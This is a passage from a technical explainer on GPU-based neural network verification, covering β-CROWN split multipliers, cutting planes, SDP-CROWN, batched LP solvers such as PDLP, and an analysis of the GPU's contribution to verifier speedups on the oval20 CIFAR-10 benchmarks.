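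Even the gradient version needs shortcuts. Ideally, every intermediate bound would have its own set of slopes, but a network with five hidden layers of 500 unstable neurons each would then need about 5 million. Wang and colleagues shared slopes among the neurons of a layer, which left about 10,000, while Xu and colleagues used a single set of 2,500 for all the bounds. Wang and colleagues also found it too slow to recompute all the intermediate bounds for every subproblem. Their verifier tunes these bounds once before the search starts, then updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits.

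### What the verifier lost without the LP

Replacing the LP with bound propagation made the search incomplete, because bound propagation doesn't keep a split as a constraint the way an LP solver does. After a split, it treats the ReLU as linear but still minimizes over the whole input region, including inputs that violate the split.

Xu and colleagues give a tiny counterexample. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed by two separate neurons. The output is always 0, so f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems:

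| Split on the first ReLU | Split on the second ReLU | f becomes | Bound from propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x − x | 0 |
| x < 0 | x < 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| x < 0 | x ≥ 0 | 0 − x | −1 |
| x ≥ 0 | x < 0 | x − 0 | −1 |

Neither mixed-sign subproblem contains any inputs, but bound propagation still returns a lower bound of −1 for both. The verifier has no ReLUs left to split, so it can never prove this trivially true property. An LP solver given the splits as constraints would prove that f can't fall below 0.

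Xu and colleagues fixed this by occasionally using an LP solver again. They prove that the search is complete again if the solver detects every contradictory subproblem that has no ReLUs left to split. Their program calls the solver earlier, when the pool of unsolved subproblems reaches 12,000, and uses the tuned intermediate bounds to build each LP. If the solver can discard a subproblem, the program also tries the parent, because discarding the parent removes the whole branch below it.

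This restored completeness, but most subproblems are not contradictory, and their bounds still came from a minimum over a set that included inputs the splits rule out. This made the bounds looser than necessary, which led to extra splits.

### Turning splits into multipliers

Wang and colleagues solved both problems in β-CROWN by putting the splits into the backward pass. Suppose a subproblem contains the split z ≥ 0, and take any number β ≥ 0. For every input in the subproblem βz is nonnegative, so

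f ≥ f − βz

In the subproblem where z ≥ 0, f − βz is at most f for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on f − βz over the whole region C is also a lower bound on f in the subproblem. This helps because bound propagation can minimize over C, which is a simple box, but not over the irregular part of C that satisfies the split. For a split z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead of subtracting it.

The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the general form of the argument is

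min over x in C with z ≥ 0 of f
= min over x in C of [max over β ≥ 0 of (f − βz)]
≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [min over x in C of (f − βz)]

The equality holds because the inner maximum excludes inputs with z < 0. For these inputs, the expression grows without bound as β increases, so they cannot attain the minimum. If z ≥ 0, the best β is 0, which leaves f unchanged. The inequality is weak duality. After the swap, the same β must be used for every x, which can lower the result but not raise it.

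Including the split constraints takes one extra addition per ReLU layer. After the backward pass multiplies the coefficients by their slopes, it subtracts β from the coefficient of each neuron split to z ≥ 0 and adds β for each neuron split to z < 0, then continues to the next linear layer. If every β is zero, the result is ordinary CROWN. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the same gradient ascent, which Wang and colleagues ran for 20 steps, can tune β along with the slopes.

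In the subproblem of the counterexample with x < 0 for the first ReLU and x ≥ 0 for the second, f became −x. With a multiplier for each split, the expression to minimize is

−x + β₁x − β₂x = (β₁ − β₂ − 1)x

and its minimum over the box is −|β₁ − β₂ − 1|. This is −1 when both multipliers are zero. Its derivative is then 1 for β₁ and −1 for β₂, so a step of size 1 raises β₁ to 1, while β₂ has to stay at zero. The bound becomes 0, which proves f ≥ 0 without a solver.

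The two splits in that example almost agree, since they meet at x = 0. When splits contradict each other by a clear margin, the bound grows without limit. Change the second ReLU's input to x − 0.5 and consider the subproblem with x < 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Here f becomes 0.5 − x, and if both multipliers equal β, the verifier minimizes

0.5 − x + βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x + 0.5β

The minimum over the box is −0.5 + 0.5β, which is 0.5 at β = 2 and 49.5 at β = 100, and it grows without limit as β increases. All these bounds are valid because the subproblem has no feasible points that could violate them. In LP theory, an unbounded dual means that the original problem has no feasible solution. The verifier needs almost no special code for this case because it already discards any subproblem whose bound is positive.

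Wang and colleagues prove that with fixed intermediate bounds and the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN's bound equals the minimum of the LP with the split constraints. Each multiplier β corresponds to the LP's dual variable for one split. If the verifier also tunes the intermediate bounds, its bound can again be tighter than this LP's.

The method is also complete. When every unstable ReLU is split, no slopes remain and the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so gradient ascent with a suitable line search reaches the exact minimum. A few steps may not be enough to expose a contradiction, and the verifier then makes unnecessary splits, but its results are still correct. Most runs finish or time out long before every unstable ReLU is split, so the guarantee matters less in practice than the tighter bounds.

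Wang and colleagues tuned the slopes and multipliers separately and together on two CIFAR-10 networks, testing 100 properties of each network. On the larger network, with 6,244 ReLUs, the average time was 149 seconds with slopes alone, 89 seconds with multipliers alone, and 78 seconds with both. On the smaller network, with 3,172 ReLUs, the average was about 163 seconds with either alone and 118 seconds with both.

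### What came from derivatives and what came from theory

The multipliers came from duality theory, which is much older than tensor libraries. Duality theory supplied a formula with free parameters, a proof that the formula is sound for all their allowed values, and the link to the LP. Automatic differentiation only computed the formula's derivatives.

For a plain network with fixed intermediate bounds, a person could easily work out the derivatives by hand. This becomes much harder when the output bound depends on thousands of earlier bounds, each with its own backward pass, and when the network has skip connections or unusual layers. The auto_LiRPA library had already expressed its bounding rules in PyTorch operations, so PyTorch could compute the derivatives for all such networks without extra code. Other GPU verifiers of the time, such as those based on Lagrangian decomposition, used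 hand-derived update formulas. Later verifiers also added multipliers for cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten a relaxation.

GPUPoly's custom code, written in C++ and NVIDIA's CUDA, used the GPU without providing derivatives. It sets every slope by a fixed rule, as DeepPoly does. In Müller and colleagues' tests, it could verify a network of about a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds, while the PyTorch version of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of the networks. But Xu and colleagues point out that tuning GPUPoly's bounds would require someone to write the gradient code by hand. On these networks, then, using a tensor library made tuning easy but limited the size of network that could be verified.

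The obstacle to implementing α-CROWN in C++ was the lack of an automatic differentiation library, not the language itself. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents the first C++ version. Luna is built on Torch, the library underneath PyTorch, which computes the derivatives used to optimize the slopes "without requiring custom differentiation logic". On benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, Luna's bounds were as tight as auto_LiRPA's or tighter, and its overall running time was lower.

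However, someone still has to write a family of valid relaxations for each operation before automatic differentiation can help search it. Luna, for example, can bound a network with sigmoid activations but can't yet tune the slopes for them. The family is simple for ReLU, but for a curved function such as GELU, which many language models use, changing a line's slope can make it cross the curve, and the bound is then no longer sound.

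Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, get around this by computing the line's height from its slope. For an activation function s and any slope m, they set the offset to

b(m) = the largest value of s(x) − mx for x between l and u

If the offset b(m) is the largest value of the curve minus mx over the input interval, the line mx + b(m) lies on or above the curve there for any slope m. For tanh between −1 and 1 with a slope of 0.5, the largest value of tanh(x) − 0.5x is about 0.266, at x ≈ 0.88, so an offset of about 0.266 gives a valid upper line. When gradient ascent changes the slope, the offset changes with it.

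For tanh and the sigmoid, a formula gives the few points where the largest value can occur. For functions without such a formula, proving soundness again after every tuning step would be far too slow, so the program encloses the curve between straight segments once, before tuning starts, and finds the offset from those segments. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN, and verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods.

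Tuning can also be nearly useless when the family of bounds is unsuitable, as happens when the input region is a ball instead of a box. A ball of radius ρ contains every input whose straight-line distance from x₀ is at most ρ. Standard bound propagation puts a box around the ball to bound the neurons, but with n inputs the corners of that box are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a better family from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that can capture how neurons constrain each other. Solving such programs directly takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the network's size, which rules out large networks. SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer, λ, and every positive value of λ gives a valid bound.

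Suppose f is minus the sum of 100 ReLUs, one for each input, and the region is a ball of radius 1 around the origin. The true minimum is −10, where every input is 0.1. Standard bound propagation treats each input as ranging from −1 to 1 and uses the upper line (x + 1)/2 for every ReLU. Its bound is −55. Tuning can't improve it, because the lower lines, the only ones with a free slope, never come in. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of 1/2 but replaces the offset. In this example its bound is

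−5 − (λ + 25/λ)/2

which is −18 at λ = 1. Gradient ascent raises λ until it reaches 5, where the bound is exactly −10.

The difference was also large on a real CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues verified 2.5% of images with α-CROWN, 5.0% with β-CROWN and 63.5% with SDP-CROWN, which took 73 seconds per image. A crude method that multiplies together bounds on how much each layer can stretch its input verified 47.5% almost instantly.

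The original method of tuning slopes with gradients still works well for box-shaped regions. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies systems controlled by neural networks, describes it as competitive with LP relaxations and efficient on GPUs.

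## Could solver-based methods use GPUs?

β-CROWN can match the bound of a linear program without calling an LP solver, so a GPU can clearly do much of an LP solver's job. Whether the older verifiers could have moved to GPUs too depends on which part of the solver is meant. The standard algorithms inside LP, MILP and SMT solvers suit GPUs badly. The relaxations they solve are a different matter, and by 2021 researchers had rewritten several of them for GPUs.

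### Why the standard solvers stayed on the CPU

The points that satisfy a linear program's constraints form a polyhedron, and if there is an optimum, at least one optimal point usually lies at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to corner. Each move, called a pivot, goes like this:

1. Work out which edges leading away from the current corner improve the objective, and choose one.
2. Find how far the solution can move along that edge before it meets another constraint.
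3. Move there, and update the factorized matrix that describes the current corner.

Each pivot starts from the matrix the previous one updated, so a solver can't run pivots in parallel. A single pivot also involves too little arithmetic to keep a GPU's thousands of processing units busy. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, ran the commercial solver Gurobi on LPs from 20 network verification problems. Gurobi's simplex method averaged about 500 to 900 pivots per LP, depending on the problem.

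Interior-point methods, the main alternative, move through the inside of the polyhedron and take far fewer steps. But each step requires solving a large system of equations, usually by factorizing a sparse matrix. Eliminating a variable creates new nonzero entries in places that depend on the matrix, so the work splits into uneven pieces, some of which can't start until others finish.

Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, compared CPU and GPU times for these operations on 383 LPs. The GPU's advantage in multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector grew with the size of the matrix and exceeded 100-fold. For Cholesky factorization, the speedup varied with no clear pattern, and for LDL factorization, the GPU had little or no advantage on average. Factorization also took much more memory. For a typical problem, which occupied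 4.9 megabytes, multiplying by the matrix needed about 1 megabyte more, while Cholesky factorization needed 481.

In branch and bound, simplex has the further advantage of warm starts. The LP at a new node differs only slightly from its parent's, so the solver can start from the parent's final corner and often finish in a few pivots. This is hard to reproduce on a GPU because each node depends on its parent's stored state, and two nodes may need quite different numbers of pivots. A GPU method that solves every LP from scratch loses this advantage. Blin and colleagues point out that an earlier GPU study overestimated its speedup by leaving warm starts out of the comparison. Warm starts may help verifiers less than other users of MILP solvers, though, because a split can change many intermediate bounds and therefore many of the LP's triangles.

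The search in an SMT solver is even less regular. After each contradiction, a solver such as Planet stores a rule, called a clause, that forbids the combination of choices responsible. It then backtracks, sometimes undoing several choices at once, and its next step depends on the new clause. If a GPU ran a thousand such searches together, they would soon be at different depths with different clauses, reading scattered parts of memory, and the threads of a warp would rarely need the same instruction. Only the search has this problem, so a verifier can learn clauses on the CPU and compute bounds on the GPU, as NeuralSAT does.

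### How long one LP took

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, measured LP times on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They used Gurobi and gave each property one CPU core.

| Network | ReLUs | Average time for one LP | LPs per hour on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 1.1 s | 3,300 |
| Wide | 6,244 | 4.9 s | 730 |
| Deep | 6,756 | 9.6 s | 375 |

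Doubling the number of ReLUs more than quadrupled the time. The Deep network has 8% more ReLUs than the Wide one, but its LPs took twice as long. These LPs accounted for almost all of the running time. On the Deep network, BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that solves LPs, averaged 4,016 seconds and 417 branches, or 9.6 seconds per branch.

Lu and Kumar called the LPs the main bottleneck and kept their networks small for that reason. They trained a second neural network to choose which ReLU to split. It took at most 0.08 seconds per choice and roughly halved the number of branches, but the remaining LPs were solved as before. Its training examples came from strong branching, which tries many possible splits and solves both of the resulting LPs for each. One example, with about 140 candidate ReLUs, took around 200 seconds to produce.

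Solvers were still the best choice on small enough networks. For an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, a MILP solver averaged 411 seconds per property, while the learned method took 547 and BaBSR 878. With 4,804 ReLUs, the MILP solver timed out on 99% of properties.

### Relaxations rewritten for the GPU

Any valid choice of dual multipliers gives a lower bound, so a verifier can keep the relaxation without using the simplex method. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues did this in 2020 with Lagrangian decomposition, which solves the same triangle relaxation that Planet uses.

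The method gives each hidden neuron's input z two copies, one for the linear layer that computes it and one for the ReLU that uses it. It replaces the constraint that the copies be equal with a term in the objective, θ times their difference, where the multiplier θ can take any value. The problem then splits into small subproblems that a program can solve separately.

The two-input example from the earlier sections shows how this works. The function is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.5, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The linear layer's share of the objective is

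−x₁ + θ₁(x₁ + x₂) + θ₂(x₁ − x₂)

and its minimum over the box is −|θ₁ + θ₂ − 1| − |θ₁ − θ₂|. Each ReLU's share is h − θz, which has to be minimized over the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The minimum of a linear function over a triangle lies at a corner, so it is the smallest of 2θ, 0 and 2 − 2θ. For θ between 0 and 1 that is 0. Adding the pieces gives

f ≥ 0.5 − |θ₁ + θ₂ − 1| − |θ₁ − θ₂|

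This is the same formula that bound propagation gave, with θ in place of the slope α, so in this example tuning slopes and solving the decomposed LP are the same calculation.

Every step of the method suits a GPU. Each ReLU requires comparing only three numbers, which a program can do for every neuron of every subproblem at once, and the rest is matrix products. The difference between the two copies of z is the derivative with respect to the multiplier θ, so it shows how to change θ.

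In deeper networks, the two methods pass information between layers differently. A single backward pass carries information from the output to the input, while in the decomposition, neighboring layers affect each other only from one update to the next. The decomposition therefore lets a program process all the layers at once, but it may need more updates to reach a good bound.

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) then used a tighter relaxation. The triangle uses only the sum z that enters the ReLU, not the separate inputs. Suppose h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The upper side of the triangle is h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4, which allows h = 0.25 at the point (1, 0), where the true value is 0. The inequalities h ≤ x₁/2 and h ≤ x₂/2 also hold, and the second forces h = 0 at that point. The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so their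 method works with a small "active set" of them. It tightens the bound using the current set, adds the inequality that the current solution violates most, and repeats. All of this runs on the GPU, and every intermediate result is a valid bound.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, collected results for these methods on Lu and Kumar's three networks, which had become a standard benchmark called oval20. These are the averages for 100 properties of the Base network, with a limit of one hour each:

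| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Time | Branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver on the CPU | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | BaBSR | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| Active sets | BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | FSB, a newer rule | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | Its own setup | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

Most of the figures come from earlier publications, so the machines probably differ, but some of the gaps are too large for that to matter much. The first two rows use the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing splits. Moving the relaxation from Gurobi to a GPU method let the verifier explore about 190 times as many branches and cut timeouts from 36% to 20% of the properties. The tighter relaxation then cut the number of branches by a factor of 16 but only halved the time, because each bound took longer to compute.

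β-CROWN overtook both mainly by getting through subproblems faster. Dividing branches by time gives roughly 1,800 branches per second for β-CROWN, 120 for decomposition with the newer splitting rule and 30 for active sets. It isn't obvious how much of this comes from the one-pass structure of its bounds and how much from better code or hardware. On the Deep network it also needed fewer branches, 41 on average against 368 for decomposition with the newer rule.

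A third method, SDP-FO (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), shows that running on a GPU isn't enough. Like the later SDP-CROWN, it builds on a semidefinite relaxation. A standard solver would have to store and factorize a huge matrix. SDP-FO instead works with the dual problem, where computing a bound mainly requires finding the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. An iterative method can find it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors, and each multiplication takes only forward and backward passes through the network.

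The passes are fast, but SDP-FO needs many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on seven networks, it took more than 20 hours per image on the MNIST network and more than 25 on the six CIFAR-10 networks. Each image has nine rival classes to rule out, so this is over two hours per property. β-CROWN took between 6 and 50 seconds per image and verified more images on all seven networks. It verified 70.5% of images on the MNIST network, compared with 43.4% for SDP-FO, but its lead on one CIFAR-10 network was only two percentage points. β-CROWN splits the problem and computes many looser bounds instead of tightening a single bound for hours, as SDP-FO does.

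### A solver on the CPU and a search on the GPU

Even so, bound propagation had not made solvers redundant. Zhang and colleagues found problems on which the best verifiers timed out but an ordinary MILP solver succeeded fairly quickly, sometimes without any branching. The solver did better because it used cutting planes, or cuts, which are inequalities that every real state of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate.

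Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. Since h₂ is never larger than h₁, the output is never below 0.1. The triangle relaxation treats the two neurons separately, so at x = 0 it allows h₁ = 0 together with h₂ = 0.25. This makes the LP's lower bound −0.15, which is too low to prove that the output is positive. Adding the inequality h₂ ≤ h₁ as a cut rules this point out.

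GCP-CROWN, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, puts cuts into bound propagation in the same way that β-CROWN puts in splits. For any multiplier κ ≥ 0,

f ≥ f + κ(h₂ − h₁)

because h₂ − h₁ is never positive. With the best slope, the backward pass on the right-hand side gives a bound of 0.1 − 0.25(1 − κ) for κ between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent can raise κ from 0, where the bound is −0.15, to 1, where it is exactly 0.1. The split constraints of β-CROWN are a special case in which the cut involves a single neuron.

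The cuts that MILP solvers find often include the 0-or-1 variables δ that record which case each ReLU is in. Ordinary bound propagation eliminates these variables, but GCP-CROWN brings them back as numbers between 0 and 1. A formula gives the best value for each neuron, so the calculation is still a backward pass that runs on the GPU.

The verifier uses both processors at once:

1. On the CPU, a separate process encodes the problem as a MILP and starts one copy of the commercial solver CPLEX for each rival class. It turns off CPLEX's branching, so that the solver only looks for cuts. (Gurobi can't export the cuts it finds.)
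2. On the GPU, the β-CROWN search starts at once and never waits for the solver.
3. In each round of the search, the verifier collects any new cuts and applies them to the subproblems. CPLEX derives its cuts for the whole input region, so they remain valid after any number of splits.
4. The search handles the easiest subproblems first. By the time it reaches the hard ones, CPLEX has had longer to find strong cuts.

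On the Base network, the average number of branches fell from 208,018 to 2,581, and the average time fell from 118 seconds to 4.1 seconds. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in oval20. On oval21, a harder set of 30 properties, it verified 23, while the best entrants in the 2021 competition verified 11.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler combination, using α-CROWN to compute tight intermediate bounds and then giving the whole problem to Gurobi, with no bound propagation in the search. On oval21 this verified 15 properties, more than any tool in the 2021 competition. On the Base network of oval20 it timed out on 3% of the properties, the same share as β-CROWN, but took nearly three times as long. An earlier MILP verifier, MIPplanet, had timed out on 68%. Some of that improvement may come from newer machines and solver versions, but it suggests that MILP solvers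 had done badly partly because their users gave them loose intermediate bounds. Larger networks were still difficult for the solver. On a benchmark of residual networks, the combination verified 46 of 72 properties, while α,β-CROWN verified 58.

### General LP solvers on the GPU

GCP-CROWN leaves the solver on the CPU. Meanwhile, optimization researchers have been building LP solvers that don't need matrix factorizations. The best known is PDLP, which Google researchers introduced in 2021. It is a first-order method, so it uses only gradients and matrix-vector products.

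For the problem of minimizing c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, PDLP keeps two vectors. One is a candidate solution x. The other, y, holds a price for violating each constraint. The basic update is

x_new = max(0, x + η(Aᵀy − c))
y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

where η and σ are step sizes. The first line lowers the total of the objective and the penalties, and the second adjusts the price of each constraint that x still violates. The second line uses 2x_new − x, a point slightly beyond the new x, and the method fails without this detail. Lu and Yang illustrate the problem with an LP whose only real constraint is x = 3. With x = 2, y = −2 and both step sizes at 0.2, the update gives x = 1.6 and y = −1.64, which brings the pair from a distance of 2.24 from the solution (3, 0) to 2.16. If the second line used the old x instead, y would be −1.8 and the distance would grow to 2.28. Repeating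 that version sends the pair spiraling away.

The basic update converges too slowly for practical use. On the same 383 LPs, it solved 113 to a relative accuracy of one part in 10,000 within 100,000 steps. The full PDLP, which rescales the problem, adapts its step sizes and restarts from time to time, solved 371.

The first GPU version, cuPDLP, came out in November 2023. Lu and Yang report tests of a later GPU version on an H100 against Gurobi on 16 CPU threads, with Gurobi's preliminary simplification of the problems switched off. The GPU solver solved 379 of the 383 LPs at moderate accuracy, averaging 8.6 seconds. Gurobi's interior-point method solved 374, averaging 14.9 seconds, and its dual simplex method solved 367, averaging 21.8 seconds. The GPU solver did best on the larger problems, but the interior-point method was ahead at high accuracy. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) reports that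 Gurobi, HiGHS, COPT, FICO Xpress and NVIDIA's cuOpt now include PDLP-based solvers with GPU support.

A verifier could stop such a method early. Every variable in its LP has finite bounds, so any y gives a valid lower bound, rounding errors aside. The verifier computes it by adding b·y to the smallest value that (c − Aᵀy)·x can take within the variables' bounds. Contradictory splits are a bigger concern because they produce LPs with no solution. Lu and Tang write that reliably detecting such LPs is still a practical challenge for GPU solvers of this type. A verifier would at least detect when the lower bound on such an LP becomes positive.

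PDLP was designed to solve one very large LP, but branch and bound produces many small ones. Blin and colleagues therefore solve the LPs in batches. If the LPs share the matrix A and differ only in their bounds or objectives, their candidate solutions can be stored as the columns of a matrix X, and one product AX replaces hundreds of matrix-vector products. On one test problem, the matrix products took the same time for 512 LPs as for 32.

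They first applied this to strong branching, the step that took Lu and Kumar so long. On four families of optimization problems, the GPU was 12, 34, 81 and 489 times as fast as a warm-started simplex method on eight CPU threads. But these families suit the method. On most problems in a general collection, simplex on 28 threads was faster than the GPU when it stopped after at most 200 pivots per LP, as MILP solvers commonly do.

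They also tested the method on network verification. For each of 20 problems, they minimized and maximized every variable, which required about 3,000 LPs per problem. Gurobi's simplex method, solving the LPs one by one, took 380 seconds per problem on average. The GPU took 15 seconds, with an average speedup of 25.7 times. The GPU method reached the required accuracy on 94% of the LPs before hitting a limit on the number of steps. After Gurobi's own simplification had tightened the bounds, the calculation improved about 4% of them.

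This is close to the calculation that the previous section described as too slow, in which a verifier solves separate LPs to bound every hidden neuron. A GPU can now do it in about 15 seconds on these networks. However, Blin and colleagues note that 26 CPU cores sharing the work perfectly would be as fast as their B200 GPU. The test also covers only the initial tightening of bounds, not a whole search. At about 5 milliseconds per LP, the method is much slower than β-CROWN, which took around 0.6 milliseconds per branch on the Base network, even though β-CROWN ran on older hardware and probably on a larger problem.

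### A whole search built on batched LPs

*B³-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses batched LPs for the search itself. The program solves optimization problems that contain piecewise-linear functions, such as a cost that rises at different rates over different ranges. Kaidi Xu, a co-author, was also the first author of *Fast and Complete*.

The format used by Guan and colleagues describes each function by its breakpoints and writes every point on the graph as a weighted average of two neighboring breakpoints. The LP relaxation allows any weighted average of the breakpoints, whether or not they are neighbors. For a ReLU, the breakpoints are l, 0 and u, and this is exactly the triangle relaxation. Branching then restricts each function to a shorter range of breakpoints, which for a ReLU means choosing one of its two cases. A ReLU network would therefore fit the format,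 although Guan and colleagues tested other applications.

In each round, the CPU picks a set of unsolved nodes and the GPU solves all their LPs with a batched version of PDLP's method. The CPU then discards nodes, splits others and prepares the next batch. Simplifying each LP beforehand gives the matrices different sizes, so Guan and colleagues had to write their own GPU code to do the multiplications for all the LPs in one operation. Solving the LPs takes more than 85% of the search time.

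They ran it on 43 problems in investment, staff scheduling and resource allocation, with a limit of five minutes each:

| Solver | Runs mainly on | Solutions within 1% of the best | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | CPU | 43 | 1.0 s |
| B³-PWL | GPU | 43 | 7.0 s |
| HiGHS | CPU | 40 | 25.2 s |
| SCIP | CPU | 37 | 27.1 s |
| cuOpt | CPU, with some GPU steps | 30 | 55.0 s |

B³-PWL was 9.25 times as fast as cuOpt, based on the average of the speed ratios on individual problems. cuOpt solves the LPs of its main search with simplex on the CPU. B³-PWL also beat both open-source CPU solvers, but Gurobi was seven times faster than B³-PWL. Guan and colleagues present B³-PWL as a proof of concept, not a replacement for commercial solvers.

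It is still roughly right to say that simplex and clause learning cannot use GPUs, in the sense that they run poorly on them. This was never true of the LP relaxations, since Lagrangian decomposition was used to solve one on a GPU in 2020. For general-purpose solvers, it is more accurate to say that they did not yet use GPUs. PDLP's core update dates from about 2011 and needs nothing that the GPUs of 2018 lacked, but a competitive GPU version appeared only in 2023, two years after β-CROWN.

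It is less clear that earlier GPU solvers would have changed which verifiers won. Guan and colleagues give two reasons why verification is easier than their own problem. A verifier only needs a bound good enough to determine the sign of the minimum, not its exact value, and a network's layers allow a program to compute that bound in one pass. A general solver treats the layers as thousands of constraints and satisfies them over many steps, while bound propagation builds them into every pass. A GPU solver rewritten to use both facts would probably look a lot like β-CROWN.

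## How much of the speedup came from the GPU and how much from the algorithm?

Running the same verifier on a CPU and a GPU is the most direct way to separate the GPU's contribution from the algorithm's. Wang and colleagues did this with β-CROWN on three networks that also have published times for BaBSR, a verifier that solves LPs on a CPU. Their figures suggest that better algorithms and code contributed more to the speedup than the GPU did. But the runs differ in other ways, and timeouts distort the averages.

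### One verifier on two processors

The test used the Base, Wide and Deep networks for CIFAR-10, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on a desktop computer with a 16-core Ryzen 9 5950X processor and an RTX 3090 GPU. These are the average times, with the number of timeouts in parentheses:

| Verifier and processor | Base | Wide | Deep |
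|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, CPU | 2,368 s (36) | 2,871 s (49) | 2,751 s (39) |
| β-CROWN, 1 CPU core | 249 s (4) | 178 s (4) | 47 s (0) |
| β-CROWN, 4 CPU cores | 228 s (4) | 173 s (4) | 45 s (0) |
| β-CROWN, 16 CPU cores | 223 s (4) | 172 s (4) | 44 s (0) |
| β-CROWN, 1 CPU core and GPU | 118 s (3) | 78 s (2) | 5.7 s (0) |

On Base, going from BaBSR to β-CROWN on one CPU core cuts the average from 2,368 to 249 seconds, a factor of 9.5. Adding the GPU cuts it to 118 seconds, a further factor of 2.1. The same divisions for all three networks give:

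| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR to β-CROWN on one core | 9.5 times | 16 times | 58 times |
| One core to GPU | 2.1 times | 2.3 times | 8.3 times |
| Both together | 20 times | 37 times | 483 times |

The top row covers everything that changed apart from the GPU, including the bounding method, the splitting rule, the code and the CPU itself.

The timeouts also suggest that the algorithm contributed more than the GPU. BaBSR timed out on 124 of the 300 properties, β-CROWN on one core timed out on 8, and β-CROWN with the GPU timed out on 5. β-CROWN therefore eliminated 119 timeouts, 116 of them without the GPU.

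### What the timeouts hide

The roughly 2x speedup from the GPU on Base and Wide is an underestimate, because a timed-out property counts as 3,600 seconds however fast the machine is. On Base, three of the 100 properties timed out on the GPU, which added 108 seconds to its average. Even if the GPU had solved the other 97 instantly, its average would have been only 2.3 times faster than the CPU's.

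The comparison is fairer without the timeouts. On Base, the CPU core spent 24,949 seconds on the 100 properties, including 14,400 on four timeouts, so it averaged 110 seconds for each of the 96 it solved. The GPU spent 11,823 seconds, including 10,800 on three timeouts, so it averaged 10.5 seconds for each of the 97 it solved. The GPU was therefore about 10 times as fast on solved properties. On Wide, the CPU averaged 35 seconds and the GPU 6.5, a factor of 5.5. Deep had no timeouts, so its factor of 8.3 doesn't change. The corrected factors for Base and Wide are probably still a little low, since the GPU's average includes properties that the CPU couldn't finish.

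BaBSR's averages have the same problem to a greater degree. On Base, it solved 64 properties in an average of 1,675 seconds each. That is 15 times β-CROWN's average on one core, even though β-CROWN's average includes at least 32 properties that BaBSR couldn't finish. On Wide, BaBSR's average is 61 times β-CROWN's. So the correction raises the estimates for both the GPU and the algorithm and code, but the estimate for the algorithm and code is still larger on every network.

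Comparing subproblems handled per second gives a much higher figure for the GPU's speedup. On Base, the GPU handled about 1,760 per second, while one CPU core handled 32 (7,886 in 249 seconds), so the GPU was 56 times as fast. On Wide, it was 97 times as fast.

Most of this extra throughput did little to settle properties. The three timeouts took up 91% of the GPU's time on Base, so the rate mostly describes searches that never finished. Those searches were large enough to fill the GPU's batches of 1,024 subproblems. On Deep, where properties were easier, the search needed only 41 subproblems on average, so the batches were nearly empty and the gain had to come from parallel work within each bound. For hard properties, each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems. At that rate, handling 56 times as many allows fewer than six extra levels, which on Base was enough to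 settle one more property.

### What else differed between the runs

β-CROWN used a better splitting rule than BaBSR did. BaBSR's own rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the highest estimate. The newer rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes the best few of those candidates and tests them with bound propagation. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on the GPU with BaBSR's rule, and the averages rose from 118 to 226 seconds on Base, from 78 to 118 on Wide, and from 5.7 to 6.1 on Deep. If the rule mattered as much on the CPU, then without it the factors of 9.5, 16 and 58 would fall to about 5, 11 and 54. Choosing splits well is an algorithmic improvement too, but it isn't part of the bounding method.

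The BaBSR times come from earlier work, so the machines differed as well. It is hard to say how much this matters, but one comparison gives a rough idea. *Fast and Complete*, the 2020 verifier with tuned slopes, averaged 695, 496 and 106 seconds on the three networks with a GPU. β-CROWN with its split multipliers switched off uses much the same method, and it averaged about 163, 149 and 8.6 seconds. A newer GPU, the FSB rule, more slopes to tune and better code together made a similar method 3 to 12 times as fast. A speedup of that size could account for much of the gap between BaBSR and β-CROWN on Base, though hardly all of the gap on Deep.

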